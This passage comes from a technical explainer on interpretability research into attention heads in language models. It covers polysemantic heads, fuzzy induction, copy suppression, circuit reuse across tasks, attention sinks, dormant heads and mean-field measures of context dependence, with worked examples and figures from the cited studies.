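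Luger and colleagues collected the queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs where the head writes the largest vectors, because the attention patterns alone would not show whether the head treats these cases differently. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three sets, the first few directions separated years, split words and line breaks into clusters. The researchers had labeled the pairs using simple rules about the tokens, so the labels did not depend on the PCA.

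The separate clusters and the head's weights both suggest that years and split words are different roles, even though in both cases the head attends from a later piece to an earlier piece of something the tokenizer has split. In the head's QK circuit, the features that interact most strongly with a year feature are all about years.

Neither argument is conclusive. Luger and colleagues treat PCA as a way to generate hypotheses, because a direction with a lot of variance may have no effect on attention scores. The clusters also do not show that each role affects the model's predictions. The head writes a large vector in all three cases, but showing that the predictions depend on it would require ablating the head separately on years and on split words. The researchers say they are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic.

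Even the years role is narrower than individual examples suggested. In those examples, QK attribution paired a feature for the token "1" with one for the three-digit ending, which suggests that the head responds to every year up to 1999. When Luger and colleagues put different years into a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. The tokenizer splits 1987 in the same way, and neither the attention patterns nor the feature pairs had shown any sign of a cut-off.

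### How fixed weights can produce several roles

A head can have several roles without any change in its weights if each role uses different directions in the residual stream. To see how, split the two circuits into single-direction parts again:

$$\frac{W_{QK}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} = \sum_r a_r\, u_r v_r^{T}, \qquad W_{OV} = \sum_r z_r w_r^{T}$$

The head matches $u_r$ at the destination to $v_r$ at the source with strength $a_r$. It also reads $w_r$ at the source and writes $z_r$. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that weights have no effect on an input if they read only from directions absent from its activations.

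Suppose a hypothetical head has one part for years and another for line breaks, each with $a_r = 4$. All the directions involved are at right angles to each other and have a strength of 1. The text so far contains a "1" and a line break, and we ignore all other sources.

| Signal at the destination | Score, "1" | Score, line break | Weight, "1" | Weight, line break | Vector written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
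| Three-digit ending | 4 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.02 | $0.98\,z_1 + 0.02\,z_2$ |
| Line break | 0 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.98 | $0.02\,z_1 + 0.98\,z_2$ |
| Both | 4 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | $0.50\,z_1 + 0.50\,z_2$ |

In the first two rows, the head does two jobs with almost no interference between them. The directions do not have to be exactly at right angles. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ had a cosine similarity of 0.25, the "1" would get a score of 1 at a line break, and its weight would rise only from 0.02 to 0.05. But the two roles share one softmax, so they compete when both signals occur at the same position. This cannot happen with years and line breaks, because no token is both, but it can happen with succession and acronyms. As Gould and colleagues point out, a text that mentions "the First Limited Corporation" could continue with either "Second" or "FLC".

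Later layers also have to distinguish the roles, which they can do if $z_1$ and $z_2$ point in different directions. Luger and colleagues note that heads differ from MLP neurons here. A neuron always writes along the same direction, so if it responds to two unrelated things, later layers need the outputs of other neurons to distinguish them. A head can write along many directions, so its output alone may be enough.

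Gould and colleagues identified some of the directions that L12H0 uses in one of its roles, predicting the next item in a sequence. After the first MLP, tokens such as "2", "32", "February" and "second" share a feature that represents a last digit of 2, and the other digits have similar features. The head's OV circuit turns each of these features into higher logits for tokens with the next digit. When the researchers subtracted the feature for 5 from the vector for "fifth" and added the one for 7, the head promoted "eighth" above the other ordinals. Similar edits failed for days of the week and letters, so these features are only part of what the head reads. The acronym role presumably depends on other directions that carry a word's first letter, but the researchers did not trace them.

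Separate directions in a head can serve the same role. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) split the matrices of GPT-2 small into singular directions and learned which ones the model needs for the Mary-and-John task. A model reduced to about 9% of the directions gave the same answer as the full model in 77% of cases. In the name mover L9H6, one direction separates names from words for actions such as "went", another responds to names, often more strongly to their first mention, and a third responds almost only to the first token of the text.

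Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the head performs several independent computations. But the first two both help find a name, so they are better described as parts of one role. The third may only reflect the head's resting position. The researchers also acknowledge that they have not shown how each direction affects the model as a whole. Singular directions are at right angles by construction, and a head's roles need not follow them.

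The known roles also vary in how much they depend on upstream content. The line-width role needs the character counts that earlier heads supply, whereas the feature pairs for years contain little beyond the identity of the two tokens. Nobody has identified which first-layer contributions, if any, switch L1H4 from one behaviour to another. One way to find out would be to keep the sources fixed and patch in only the query from a text where the head behaves differently.

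It is also unclear why training combines particular roles in one head. Saving parameters would explain why heads have several roles, but not why the same head handles succession and acronyms. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* suggests that polysemanticity increases with model size, but the survey by Kissane and colleagues covers every head only in GPT-2 small, so it cannot be used to test this.

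Luger and colleagues propose a stricter test of whether a head's roles are separate. Researchers would look for weights for three new heads, each of which performs only one of the line-width head's behaviours, and check that their outputs together reproduce the original head's output. No one has yet done this for the line-width head. Even a successful split might be incomplete if some of the behaviours are also spread over other heads, which is called attention superposition.

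## Heads with one general role that looks different from task to task

A head that does different things on different texts may still follow a single rule. Suppose a head attends to whatever earlier layers have marked as relevant and copies it. It would copy the right option in a quiz, and it might copy "positive" in a list of labelled film reviews. Someone who had seen only one kind of text would describe it as a quiz head or a sentiment head, and someone who had seen both might call it polysemantic, even though only the marked content differs.

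A polysemantic head's weights contain separate directions for its separate jobs. A head with one general role looks different from task to task mostly because earlier layers mark different things.

### Telling one role from several

One test uses the key matrix. Take two features that could mark a source as relevant for different reasons, with directions $d_a$ and $d_c$. In the residual stream they may be nearly at right angles. To see whether the head treats them alike, we compare them after the key matrix has acted on them:

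$$\cos_K(a,c) = \frac{(W_K d_a)\cdot(W_K d_c)}{\lVert W_K d_a\rVert\,\lVert W_K d_c\rVert}$$

If the cosine similarity between the two features' key contributions is close to 1, the contributions are nearly the same apart from their length, so any query that gives a high score to one feature tends to give a high score to the other. If it is close to 0, a query can pick out either feature without the other, which separate roles require.

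For example, take a stream with three dimensions and a head with two-number keys:

$$W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Features compared | Cosine in the stream | Cosine after $W_K$ |
|---|---|---|
| "Correct answer" (1, 0, 0) and "sentiment label" (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| "Correct answer" (1, 0, 0) and "first digit of a year" (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

This head distinguishes both correct answers and sentiment labels from digits, but not from each other. The same test works for destinations, with $W_Q$ in place of $W_K$.

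For a head to have a single role, its sources must have similar keys, and its OV circuit must do the same thing with the content at each source. Similar keys alone are not enough, because the OV circuit could copy the content at one source and write its opposite at the other. The proposed rule should also predict the head's behaviour on new texts, including those where the head should do nothing.

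### Fuzzy induction

The poetry head that Luger and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to specialize in rhyme when it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". In the same text, it also performs ordinary induction, attending from the "m" of "I'm" to the token that followed an earlier "I'm". Both cases fit one rule, in which the head finds an earlier token that resembles the current one and copies the token after it. Ordinary induction is the special case where the two tokens being compared are identical.

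The researchers call this fuzzy induction, though only the matching is fuzzy. In the rhyme case, the strongest feature pair in the OV circuit connects "the current token is a line break" at the source with "predict a line break" in the output, as in literal copying.

What counts as a resemblance depends on the features that earlier layers have written. Luger and colleagues found other heads that match a word with its translation or its opposite, "aunt" with "uncle", or the first item of one list with the first item of another. Induction heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in the middle layers match more loosely, as we would expect if the model must first compute features for sounds and meanings. The induction score, a common way of finding induction heads, averages a head's attention over cases where the exact current token has occurred before, so it can overlook a head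 that matches mostly on meaning.

A head can also promote a word other than the one it attends to. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, studied heads in InternLM2-1.8B that attend to one word and promote a related one. In their illustration, the text has mentioned that a pen is for writing, and such a head attends to "pen" and raises the logit of "writing". They measured what share of a head's boost to earlier words in the text goes to the related word. By this measure, 5 to 15 heads stood out for each of seven relations, such as "used for" and "part of".

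Some relations seemed to cluster in certain heads, and some heads promoted the related word in both directions. Such a head might follow one broad rule, "promote related words", or store several relations separately. Ren and colleagues report scores averaged for each relation, which cannot distinguish between the two.

### Selecting an answer

In 2025, Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when World War II ended and gave it the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answered "B".

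Using QK attribution, the researchers found a fairly small group of heads whose attention scores depended on "correct answer" features at the source. Part of the score came from pairing these features with the constant bias on the query side, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context. Another part came from pairing the same features with those active when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question, which strengthens the tendency on such questions.

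They then changed the "correct answer" features on the key side, in three versions of the experiment:

1. They weakened the features on the tokens of option B.
2. They weakened them on B and added them to A.
3. They weakened them on B and added them to C.

The question, the options and the weights stayed the same throughout, but Kamath and colleagues report that the model's answer changed with the steering. They report that these results support their account.

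Earlier layers have already marked the right option, so the heads don't need to store historical facts. An attribution graph of the prompt suggests that the mark comes from features in the question that represent the end of World War II and features at "1945" that link that year to the end of the war. The researchers could not trace the mark's origin further because the SAE's errors obscured the connections between tokens.

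Luger and colleagues later examined one of these answer-selection heads on a broad range of text. None of the examples with the strongest attention were multiple-choice questions, which make up a small part of the data. The head was also active when the model had to give a sentiment label and in a dialogue between two speakers. In every example they analysed, the OV circuit copied content from the attended token. The QK circuit matched a feature for content marked as relevant with a feature for being about to produce such content. They suggest that the head helps the model repeat earlier context by identifying which entity is about to come up.

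These examples look alike but involve different features. For instance, the query feature for multiple choice is never active together with the key feature for sentiment. Principal component analysis was also inconclusive. The head's queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud, whereas those of the polysemantic line-width head split into clusters.

The researchers therefore applied the key-matrix test, starting from the "correct answer" feature. The features that ended up closest to it were nearly orthogonal to it in the residual stream, and they also marked relevant content in contexts well beyond multiple choice. The query side gave a similar result. In the line-width head, by contrast, the features that interact most strongly with a year feature are all about years.

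Closeness alone would be weak evidence, because the researchers searched a dictionary of ten million features. If the features pointed in random directions and the head had a width of 64, the nearest one would have a cosine of about 0.6 by chance. But features that are close only by chance should have unrelated meanings, and the ones the search found had similar meanings. A greater weakness is that the test starts from a single feature, so it can show that quiz answers and other marked content belong together, but it would miss a second role whose features lie elsewhere.

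Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has a single role, though they are not fully convinced. They have looked at only a handful of examples and have no description exact enough to check against every text. One could also test the idea by adding the sentiment feature to a wrong option in a quiz. If the head treats the marks as interchangeable, it should attend to that option.

### Copy suppression

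Wang and colleagues called head L10H7 in GPT-2 small a negative name mover, because it lowers the logit of the correct name on the Mary-and-John sentences. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explain this as one case of a rule that has nothing to do with names:

1. Earlier layers predict a token that has already occurred in the text.
2. L10H7 attends to the earlier occurrence of that token.
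3. It lowers the token's logit.

The query of head L10H7 depends on what earlier layers predict at the current position, so the token it suppresses changes with that prediction. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again, and L10H7 suppresses it, which makes "war" more likely.

On the Mary-and-John sentences, the name movers write "Mary" into the stream, and L10H7 responds to it. When the researchers replaced the name movers' input to L10H7 with activations from sentences that used other names, the head attended almost equally to both names, with an average difference of 0.08. This also helps explain the self-repair described earlier, because L10H7 has less to suppress if the name movers stop predicting "Mary". L10H7 and a similar head, L11H10, account for 39% of the self-repair by later heads on this task.

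The same rule explains how L10H7 behaves on an unrelated task. When a sequence of random tokens repeats, L10H7 suppresses the token that followed the current one earlier, whereas an induction head promotes it. L10H7 scored higher than any other head in GPT-2 small both on this measure and on suppression of the name. Someone who didn't know the rule might have given the head two task-specific labels.

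McDougall and colleagues first tested the rule in the weights. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, when L10H7 attends to a token, that token is among the ten its OV circuit suppresses most. To test the QK circuit, they used the direction that predicts a token as the query, and used the embeddings of all tokens after the first MLP as the keys. The predicted token got the highest score in 95.72% of cases.

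GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to predict them, so L10H7 might simply match a token with itself. To check this, the researchers replaced the prediction on the query side with the embedding of the current token. This made the match much weaker, so the head responds mainly to what the model predicts.

They then measured how much of the head's effect survives if it can do nothing but copy suppression. They kept the head's output only from the 5% of source tokens that the stream most strongly predicts, and from each of these they kept only the part that lowers the source token's own logit. The share explained is

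$$1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{copy suppression only}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{head removed}}}$$

where $\overline{D}$ is the average KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's predictions move from normal. If removing the head's direct effect moved them by 0.100 and keeping only copy suppression moved them by 0.023, the share would be 77%. On OpenWebText, an open reproduction of GPT-2's training text, it was 76.9%.

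It is less clear why the model learns this rule. Most heads in GPT-2 small make the model more overconfident, whereas L10H7 makes it less so. McDougall and colleagues caution that this could be a side effect. The head may have developed to correct earlier heads that copy too readily.

### The same heads on two tasks

If heads follow general rules, different tasks should share heads. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. The first is the missing-name task. In the second, the model is given one solved example, then told that there is "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter", and must give the colour of the pencil.

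They traced both circuits with path patching and kept the most important 2% of heads for each. This gave 32 heads in total, of which 25 (78%) belonged to both circuits. On both tasks, induction and duplicate-token heads detect a repeated word, and the same mover heads copy the answer, which is a name in one task and a colour in the other.

The middle step differs between the two tasks. On the missing-name task, three inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from the repeated name, and a negative mover head lowers its logit. On the colour task, three content-gatherer heads bring information about the requested object to the final position and steer the mover heads towards the right colour. This steering works poorly, since the model always names one of the three colours in the question but picks the correct one only 49.6% of the time.

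The inhibition heads are active on the colour task, but they spread their attention over all three colours and the answer to the solved example. As a result, they do not favour the right colour, and they slightly reduce performance. The negative mover head mostly attends to the first token and has very little effect.

Merullo and colleagues then forced these four heads to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours:

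| Heads redirected | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| The negative mover head | 78.1% |
| The three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The full intervention introduced no new errors. The improvement from the negative mover head is unsurprising, since it lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. The effect of the inhibition heads is more informative because it depends on how later heads respond. The movers' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, and their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The intervention did not change the movers themselves. They could already select the right colour, but on many prompts they did not receive a signal directing them to it.

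The researchers had to know the wrong colours to redirect the heads, so the 93.7% does not measure what the model could do unaided. Setting the attention by hand also bypasses the inhibition heads' QK circuits. The experiment therefore shows what these heads' OV circuits and the later heads do once the attention is right, but not whether any upstream signal could produce that attention.

Merullo and colleagues speculate that the signal comes too late for the inhibition heads to use. The content gatherers are in layers 11 to 13 and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13, so the information about which object matters may be incomplete when the inhibition heads read the stream. A deeper model might have similar heads in later layers that could use this information.

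The overlap is smaller for less similar tasks. Only 4 of 18 components in a circuit for choosing a plausible end year also belonged to the colour circuit. The circuit for naming capital cities shared 4 of 16 components with the two original circuits, all of them mover heads. The overlap also varies with model size. Of the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each original task, the two tasks shared five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Still, several of the GPT-2 XL heads from the missing-name task also copied on the colour task. Larger models may have more heads that can do the same job, so two tasks can share a mechanism without relying on the same heads.

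Shared heads can also be weaker evidence of a shared role than they seem. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared circuits for six tasks in five models. When the same method was used to find the circuits, those for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56 (the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either). When two different methods were used, the circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23. Removing another task's circuit harmed performance almost as much as removing the task's own, with a difference of 0.7 percentage points for one method and 5.4 for the other.

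Most of the shared components were MLP blocks, which Merullo and colleagues did not count in their 78%. The few shared attention heads in Llama-3.2-3B had general-purpose roles. But a component can appear in every circuit just because the model cannot function without it, so the changes in the movers after the intervention are better evidence of a common mechanism than the overlap is.

Searching for heads one task at a time can also make them look more specialised than they are. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studied heads that make a model reuse material from its prompt. Searches based on different relations found different sets of heads, but the sets shared a core of heads that also worked for other relations.

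### Can a loose description fit any head?

A claim that a head has one general role is only worth making if it could turn out to be wrong. The description "copies relevant content" would be hard to prove wrong, because it covers name movers, induction heads and the answer-selection head, and could fit almost any new example.

In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) studied heads in Llama-70B that attend to the items in a list that satisfy a condition, such as being a fruit. If a head's query encodes the condition, copying the query into another prompt should make the head apply the same condition there. The researchers took the queries from a prompt asking for a fruit and put them into a prompt that asked for a vehicle from a different list. The model then chose the fruit in the new list in 86.3% of cases.

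They had selected 79 heads using only conditions about types of object. The same heads also worked for some other conditions, but not for all:

| Condition | Share of cases where the model followed the moved query |
|---|---|
| Type of object | 86.3% |
| Person's profession | 83.6% |
| Country of a landmark | 57.6% |
| Person's nationality | 50.4% |
| Rhymes with a given word | 4.1% |

The rule fails on rhymes, so it covers meaning but not sound. When the 79 heads were removed, accuracy at picking an item fell from 100% to 22.5%. Removing a separate set of 64 heads, selected for counting matching items, reduced counting accuracy only to 89.8%, so counting does not fully rely on such heads. Moving the queries also had almost no effect when the question came before the list. The model can then check each item as it reads it and store the result in the item's residual stream, so comparing the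 items with the condition at the end is less necessary. These results apply to the 79 heads as a group. Moving a single head's query often had little effect on the answer, and Sharma and colleagues do not show that every head in the group has only this role.

McDougall and colleagues tested their explanation of L10H7 against the same objection by applying the copy-suppression restrictions to every head in layers 9 to 11. L10H7 kept the largest share of its effect, but many other heads kept more than half, so the 76.9% figure should be compared with their shares rather than with zero. The result also depends on the measure. Copy suppression explained 82% of L10H7's average effect on the model's loss, but only 45% of the size of its effects when helpful and harmful ones could not cancel out.

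The 76.9% also comes from a lenient version of the rule, which lets the head keep its normal attention to about 50 tokens in a text of 1,000. In a stricter test, the researchers recalculated the attention to each token using only the part of the stream that directly predicts that token. This explained only 25% of the head's effect. The share rose to 61% when they included related forms such as "prison" for "prisons" and fitted a separate scale and offset for every token in the vocabulary.

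The rule's failures seem to reflect a gap in the description rather than another role for the head. In 39 of the 57 worst cases out of 6,000, L10H7 attended most to a capitalised word. McDougall and colleagues think these are mostly words the head should suppress under the rule, and that their calculation missed part of the signal in the query.

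## Measuring how much a head's output depends on context

Researchers usually study a head because it does something recognisable on a particular task. To compare all the heads in a model, they need a measure that works for any head on any text. The simplest measure is whether the head writes anything. A finer measure is how closely its output matches a prediction that uses the tokens alone and ignores their order and what earlier layers have written in that text.

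### Attention sinks

In most trained models, a head that has no strong match attends mostly to the first token, usually a start marker that carries no meaning. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) named this pattern the attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a 15-billion-parameter model in which the first token received 46.7% of all attention on average, and 83% in one layer.

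Like other resting positions, the first token has a small value vector. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the token's key is also small. A small key would normally keep the attention score low, but the score is high because the key points in nearly the same direction as the queries.

Suppose the first token in a text of 100 tokens is a sink, with a score of 8 and a value of zero, and the others all score 0. The sink gets 97% of the attention, so the head writes only 3% of the other tokens' average value. Without the sink, it would write the whole average. If one of the other tokens scores 12 instead, it gets 98% of the attention and the head copies from it almost normally. The sink therefore sets a threshold that other tokens must exceed. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the same sink would get only 75% of the attention, because the other tokens' small weights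 add up.

The sink can depend on what earlier layers write to the residual stream. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) trained a small model with two attention layers on an artificial task. The first layer made the residual stream vector at the start marker much longer than at other tokens. When they zeroed everything this layer wrote, the sink in the second attention layer disappeared.

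For some tasks, softmax makes a sink unavoidable. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves this for a model that must output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. If a single attention layer gave ordinary tokens much weight at non-trigger positions, their values would have to be close to zero to keep the output near zero, and the layer could not then output their average at the trigger. It must therefore give almost all its attention to the first token at every non-trigger position. For deeper models, the proof guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. Attention based on ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and does not force the weights to sum to one, can solve the task without a sink.

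The head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes works much like this. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) describes the head's attention to the start marker as an approximate way of doing nothing.

### Active and dormant heads

Guo and colleagues call a head active where it adds a lot to the residual stream and dormant where it adds very little. Their clearest example in a real language model is L16H25 in Llama 2-7B, which attends to many different tokens on GitHub code but mostly to the first token on Wikipedia text. Zeroing its output made the model considerably worse at predicting code but hardly affected its predictions on Wikipedia text.

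The experiment shows that the head's importance depends on the kind of text. It does not identify which upstream content causes this, since code and prose differ both in their tokens and in what earlier layers compute from them. Guo and colleagues chose this head because it was easy to interpret when it becomes active. They report that many other heads also switch between the two states.

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared twelve ways of detecting inactive heads in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families. The methods were based on attention weights, value vectors or outputs. For each question in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, they zeroed the heads that a given method identified.

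On average, 12.2% of heads could be zeroed while keeping accuracy within one percentage point of normal. The most reliable sign of an inactive head was an output vector that was short compared with those of other heads in the same layer. A sink pattern, in which a head attends heavily to the first token, was a poor guide to inactivity, and selecting heads this way found only 4.6%. In the instruction-tuned OLMo-2 model, selecting heads by the relative length of their output vectors found 19.5%, while selecting them by attention to the first token found 1.5%.

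The 12.2% figure makes the alternatives look somewhat better than they are, because it uses the best of eleven methods for each model. It also applies to multiple-choice questions, where only the prediction at the last position counts. Other heads may have made up for some of the missing outputs, as they do in experiments on self-repair.

*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that removing the start marker can badly damage a model trained to rely on it, even if some of the heads that use it as an attention sink are expendable.

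### Where the rest of the attention goes

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) measured where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B attend in 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. About 60% of the attention went to sinks, which Oskin defines broadly as the start marker, the first 64 positions, line breaks and any token that receives more than 5% of a passage's attention. But the median head put at least 90% of its attention on sinks at only 3.8% of positions.

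The remaining attention was divided as follows:

| Source | Share of non-sink attention |
|---|---|
| The current token and the eight before it | 33.4% |
| 9 to 64 tokens back | 19.1% |
| Content words at least 65 tokens back | 18.4% |
| Function words and punctuation at least 65 tokens back | 17.3% |
| Induction targets, earlier occurrences of the current token and the tokens before them | 5.9% |
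| Sentence starts, numbers, formatting and matching quotation marks | 5.8% |

Oskin divided these sources into twelve narrower categories, plus the distant function words. For the median head, the largest category held 23% of its non-sink attention. This does not establish Oskin's conclusion that every head runs several operations at once. A head that only attends to fruits would spread its attention over many categories, because a fruit can be near or far. The figures also pool all positions, so a head that ran one operation at each position, but not always the same one, would look the same. When Oskin merged the categories into four families, 191 heads did almost nothing but local reading.

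The count therefore usefully describes where one model attends when processing fiction, but it doesn't identify roles. Another test by Oskin gives more information about what guides the attention. It uses 16 heads that attend to earlier occurrences of the current token, and predicts that the text will continue as it did after the occurrence selected by their attention. Adding this rule to a simple word-based forecaster raised its agreement with Mistral's top prediction by about 1.6 percentage points. Using the latest occurrence instead raised it by 0.6 to 0.7 points, and the best rule without attention raised it by just under 1 point.

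These heads do more than match the preceding words. In one novel, they helped to complete "to pay the" by attending to "to tell the coach" in the same scene. In about four out of five cases where the heads led to the right prediction and a rule based on the longest matching phrase did not, the occurrence they attended to shared no preceding token with the current position. This share would be lower if the comparison included cases where both the heads and the rule succeeded. Oskin did not ablate these heads, so the test does not show that Mistral's predictions depend on them.

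### Predicting a head's output from averages

The distance to a source is weak evidence of whether a head's behaviour is unusual. "Mary" may receive a lot of attention from "to" in one sentence because this head usually attends to names from "to". Adler, Byers and Crovella therefore compare a head with its own average behaviour in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026). They call the prediction from averages a mean field.

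They treat all occurrences of a vocabulary entry as one token type, so every "Mary" has the same type. If each type occurs at most once in a text, the method works like this:

1. Run the model on a large collection of texts. For every pair of types, record the average attention $\bar{A}_{st}$ that a destination of type $s$ gives to a source of type $t$ when $t$ is present. Also record $\mu_t$, the average vector that the head's OV circuit produces from type $t$.
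2. For a new text $X$ ending in type $s$, take the average attention to the types that are present and rescale it to sum to one.
3. Add up the average vectors using these weights.

The predicted attention and output are

$$\hat{A}_{stX} = \frac{\bar{A}_{st}}{\sum_{t' \in X} \bar{A}_{st'}}, \qquad \hat{z}_{sX} = \sum_{t \in X} \hat{A}_{stX}\, \mu_t$$

The prediction uses the tokens present but not their order. The deviation measures how far the head's actual output $z_{sX}$ points away from it:

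$$D_{sX} = 1 - \cos\left(z_{sX},\, \hat{z}_{sX}\right)$$

A deviation of 0 means that both vectors point in the same direction, and 1 means that they are at right angles. The head can depart from its average because it attends to unusual places or because the sources contain unusual content. If $A_{stX}$ is the actual attention and $u_{tX}$ the vector the OV circuit actually produces from type $t$, the difference splits exactly into two parts:

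$$z_{sX} - \hat{z}_{sX} = \underbrace{\sum_t \left(A_{stX} - \hat{A}_{stX}\right) u_{tX}}_{\text{unusual routing}} + \underbrace{\sum_t \hat{A}_{stX} \left(u_{tX} - \mu_t\right)}_{\text{context-laden values}}$$

For example, suppose a head at "to" usually gives "Mary" and "John" equal attention. The average vector is (1, 0, 0) for "Mary" and (0, 1, 0) for "John", so the predicted output is (0.5, 0.5, 0).

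| What happens in this text | Output | Deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0 |
| "Mary" gets 0.9 of the attention | (0.9, 0.1, 0) | 0.22 |
| Earlier layers have changed the vector for "Mary" to (1, 0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.18 |
| Both vectors are twice as long | (1, 1, 0) | 0 |

The second row shows unusual routing, and the third shows context-laden values. In the last row, the head writes twice as much as usual, but the deviation is still 0 because cosine similarity doesn't depend on length. For the same reason, a head that writes almost nothing can have a large deviation.

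### What the averages capture

Adler and colleagues first tested whether averages can predict how the mean residual stream vector of each token type changes through the layers. They started with the embeddings and repeatedly applied each head's average attention and the model's own MLPs, without giving the model any text. This used a version of the averages that also counts texts in which the source type is absent. They compared the results with the true means for the 1,000 most common types, using a cosine similarity that leaves out what all types have in common:

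| Prediction | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2 2B | Qwen-3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 0.907 | 0.830 | 0.816 |
| Each token on its own after a start marker | 0.797 | 0.686 | 0.521 |
| Same average attention from every destination | 0.786 | 0.682 | 0.430 |

The averages work well, and it matters which type attends to which. Counting which words occur near each other gave 0.834 for GPT-2 and 0.724 for Gemma. The method was noticeably worse for two Llama models because of the MLP step. Its prediction of what the heads write was about as good as in the other models.

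These results are about means, and averaging largely cancels out effects that differ from text to text. A head could select different names in different sentences and still have a predictable average output.

To test individual texts, the researchers replaced what the heads wrote with the mean-field prediction for each text. They did this in Pythia models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters, at 19 points during training. They replaced the output only at positions holding one of the 1,000 most common types, which make up 65% of the text. Up to about training step 100, the replacement barely changed the loss on real text, even though training had already reduced that loss by more than 3 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms).

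Replacing heads at the start of training had a small effect partly because they had barely learned to choose among sources. A typical head's average attention then varied between token types by a factor of only about 1.5, compared with more than 20 at the end of training. The effect would also be small if the predictions hardly depended on attention yet.

The replacement began to harm all three models at about step 128, and the harm grew quickly from step 1,000 to step 2,000, when induction heads form. Since the harm began well before then, other context-dependent behaviour probably contributed first. A comparison of individual heads in the smallest model supports a more specific link with induction. Through step 256, a head's deviation did not correlate significantly with how strongly it behaved as an induction head. The correlation was 0.37 at step 512 and peaked at 0.71 when induction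 heads formed.

### High deviation on different kinds of text

In trained models, the deviation is largest on prompts where the answer depends on the context:

| Prompt | GPT-2: total | Routing | Values | Gemma-2 2B: total | Routing | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens with a repeated passage | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Five solved examples and a new question | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
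| Ordinary web text | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Random tokens without repetition | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.08 |

Unusual routing makes up most of the deviation in every row. A high value is hard to interpret, as the last row shows. In GPT-2, random tokens produce as much deviation as ordinary text, although they contain nothing useful for predicting the next token. Shuffling the context increased the loss by 2.53 nats on ordinary text but by only 0.20 on random tokens. The averages come from web text, so part of the deviation on random tokens reflects how unusual the input is.

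### Which heads deviate most

Adler and colleagues also ranked all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on web text. For each destination type, they averaged the actual and predicted outputs over many texts before comparing them. The top twenty include the induction heads L5H5, L6H9 and L7H10, all three name movers from the Mary-and-John task, and two backup name movers.

Five other heads carry information about position, including the three with the highest deviation. For these five, 90 to 99% of the variation in output for a given type lies in the directions GPT-2 uses for position. They rank high because the prediction ignores token order, not because of in-context learning.

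The deviation therefore shows that something besides the token types affects a head, but not what the head does. The researchers took some labels from earlier studies and found others by looking at the texts where a head deviated most. In each of its eight most extreme cases, L9H8 seemed to carry the topic of the text. The researchers could not find a convincing description for some other heads.

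Splitting the deviation into routing and values narrows the possibilities a little. Routing accounts for most of the deviation in the induction heads, while values account for most of it in the name movers. But a head with several roles, such as L1H4 in the small four-layer model, would still get a single score for all of them.

The previous-token heads L1H0, L2H3 and L2H5 and the duplicate-token heads L0H1 and L3H0 rank near the bottom, even though other heads depend on them for context. A duplicate-token head at "John" attends to "John", so the destination type predicts the source type. A previous-token head's attention is hard to predict in a single text, but on average it goes to the types that usually precede the current one, and this pattern is already included in the averages. L3H0 still helps give later heads the information that a name has occurred twice. Adler and colleagues suggest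 that early heads generally apply the same rule everywhere and that later heads use the results selectively.

The ranking also leaves out heads whose dependence on upstream content is well established. None of the four S-inhibition heads is in the top twenty, and neither is the copy-suppression head L10H7. L5H1 is also missing, although its deviation rose more than any other head's when the researchers gave the model the same passage twice. Because the ranking averages over web text, it gives little weight to behaviour that most texts do not trigger.

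### Function vectors

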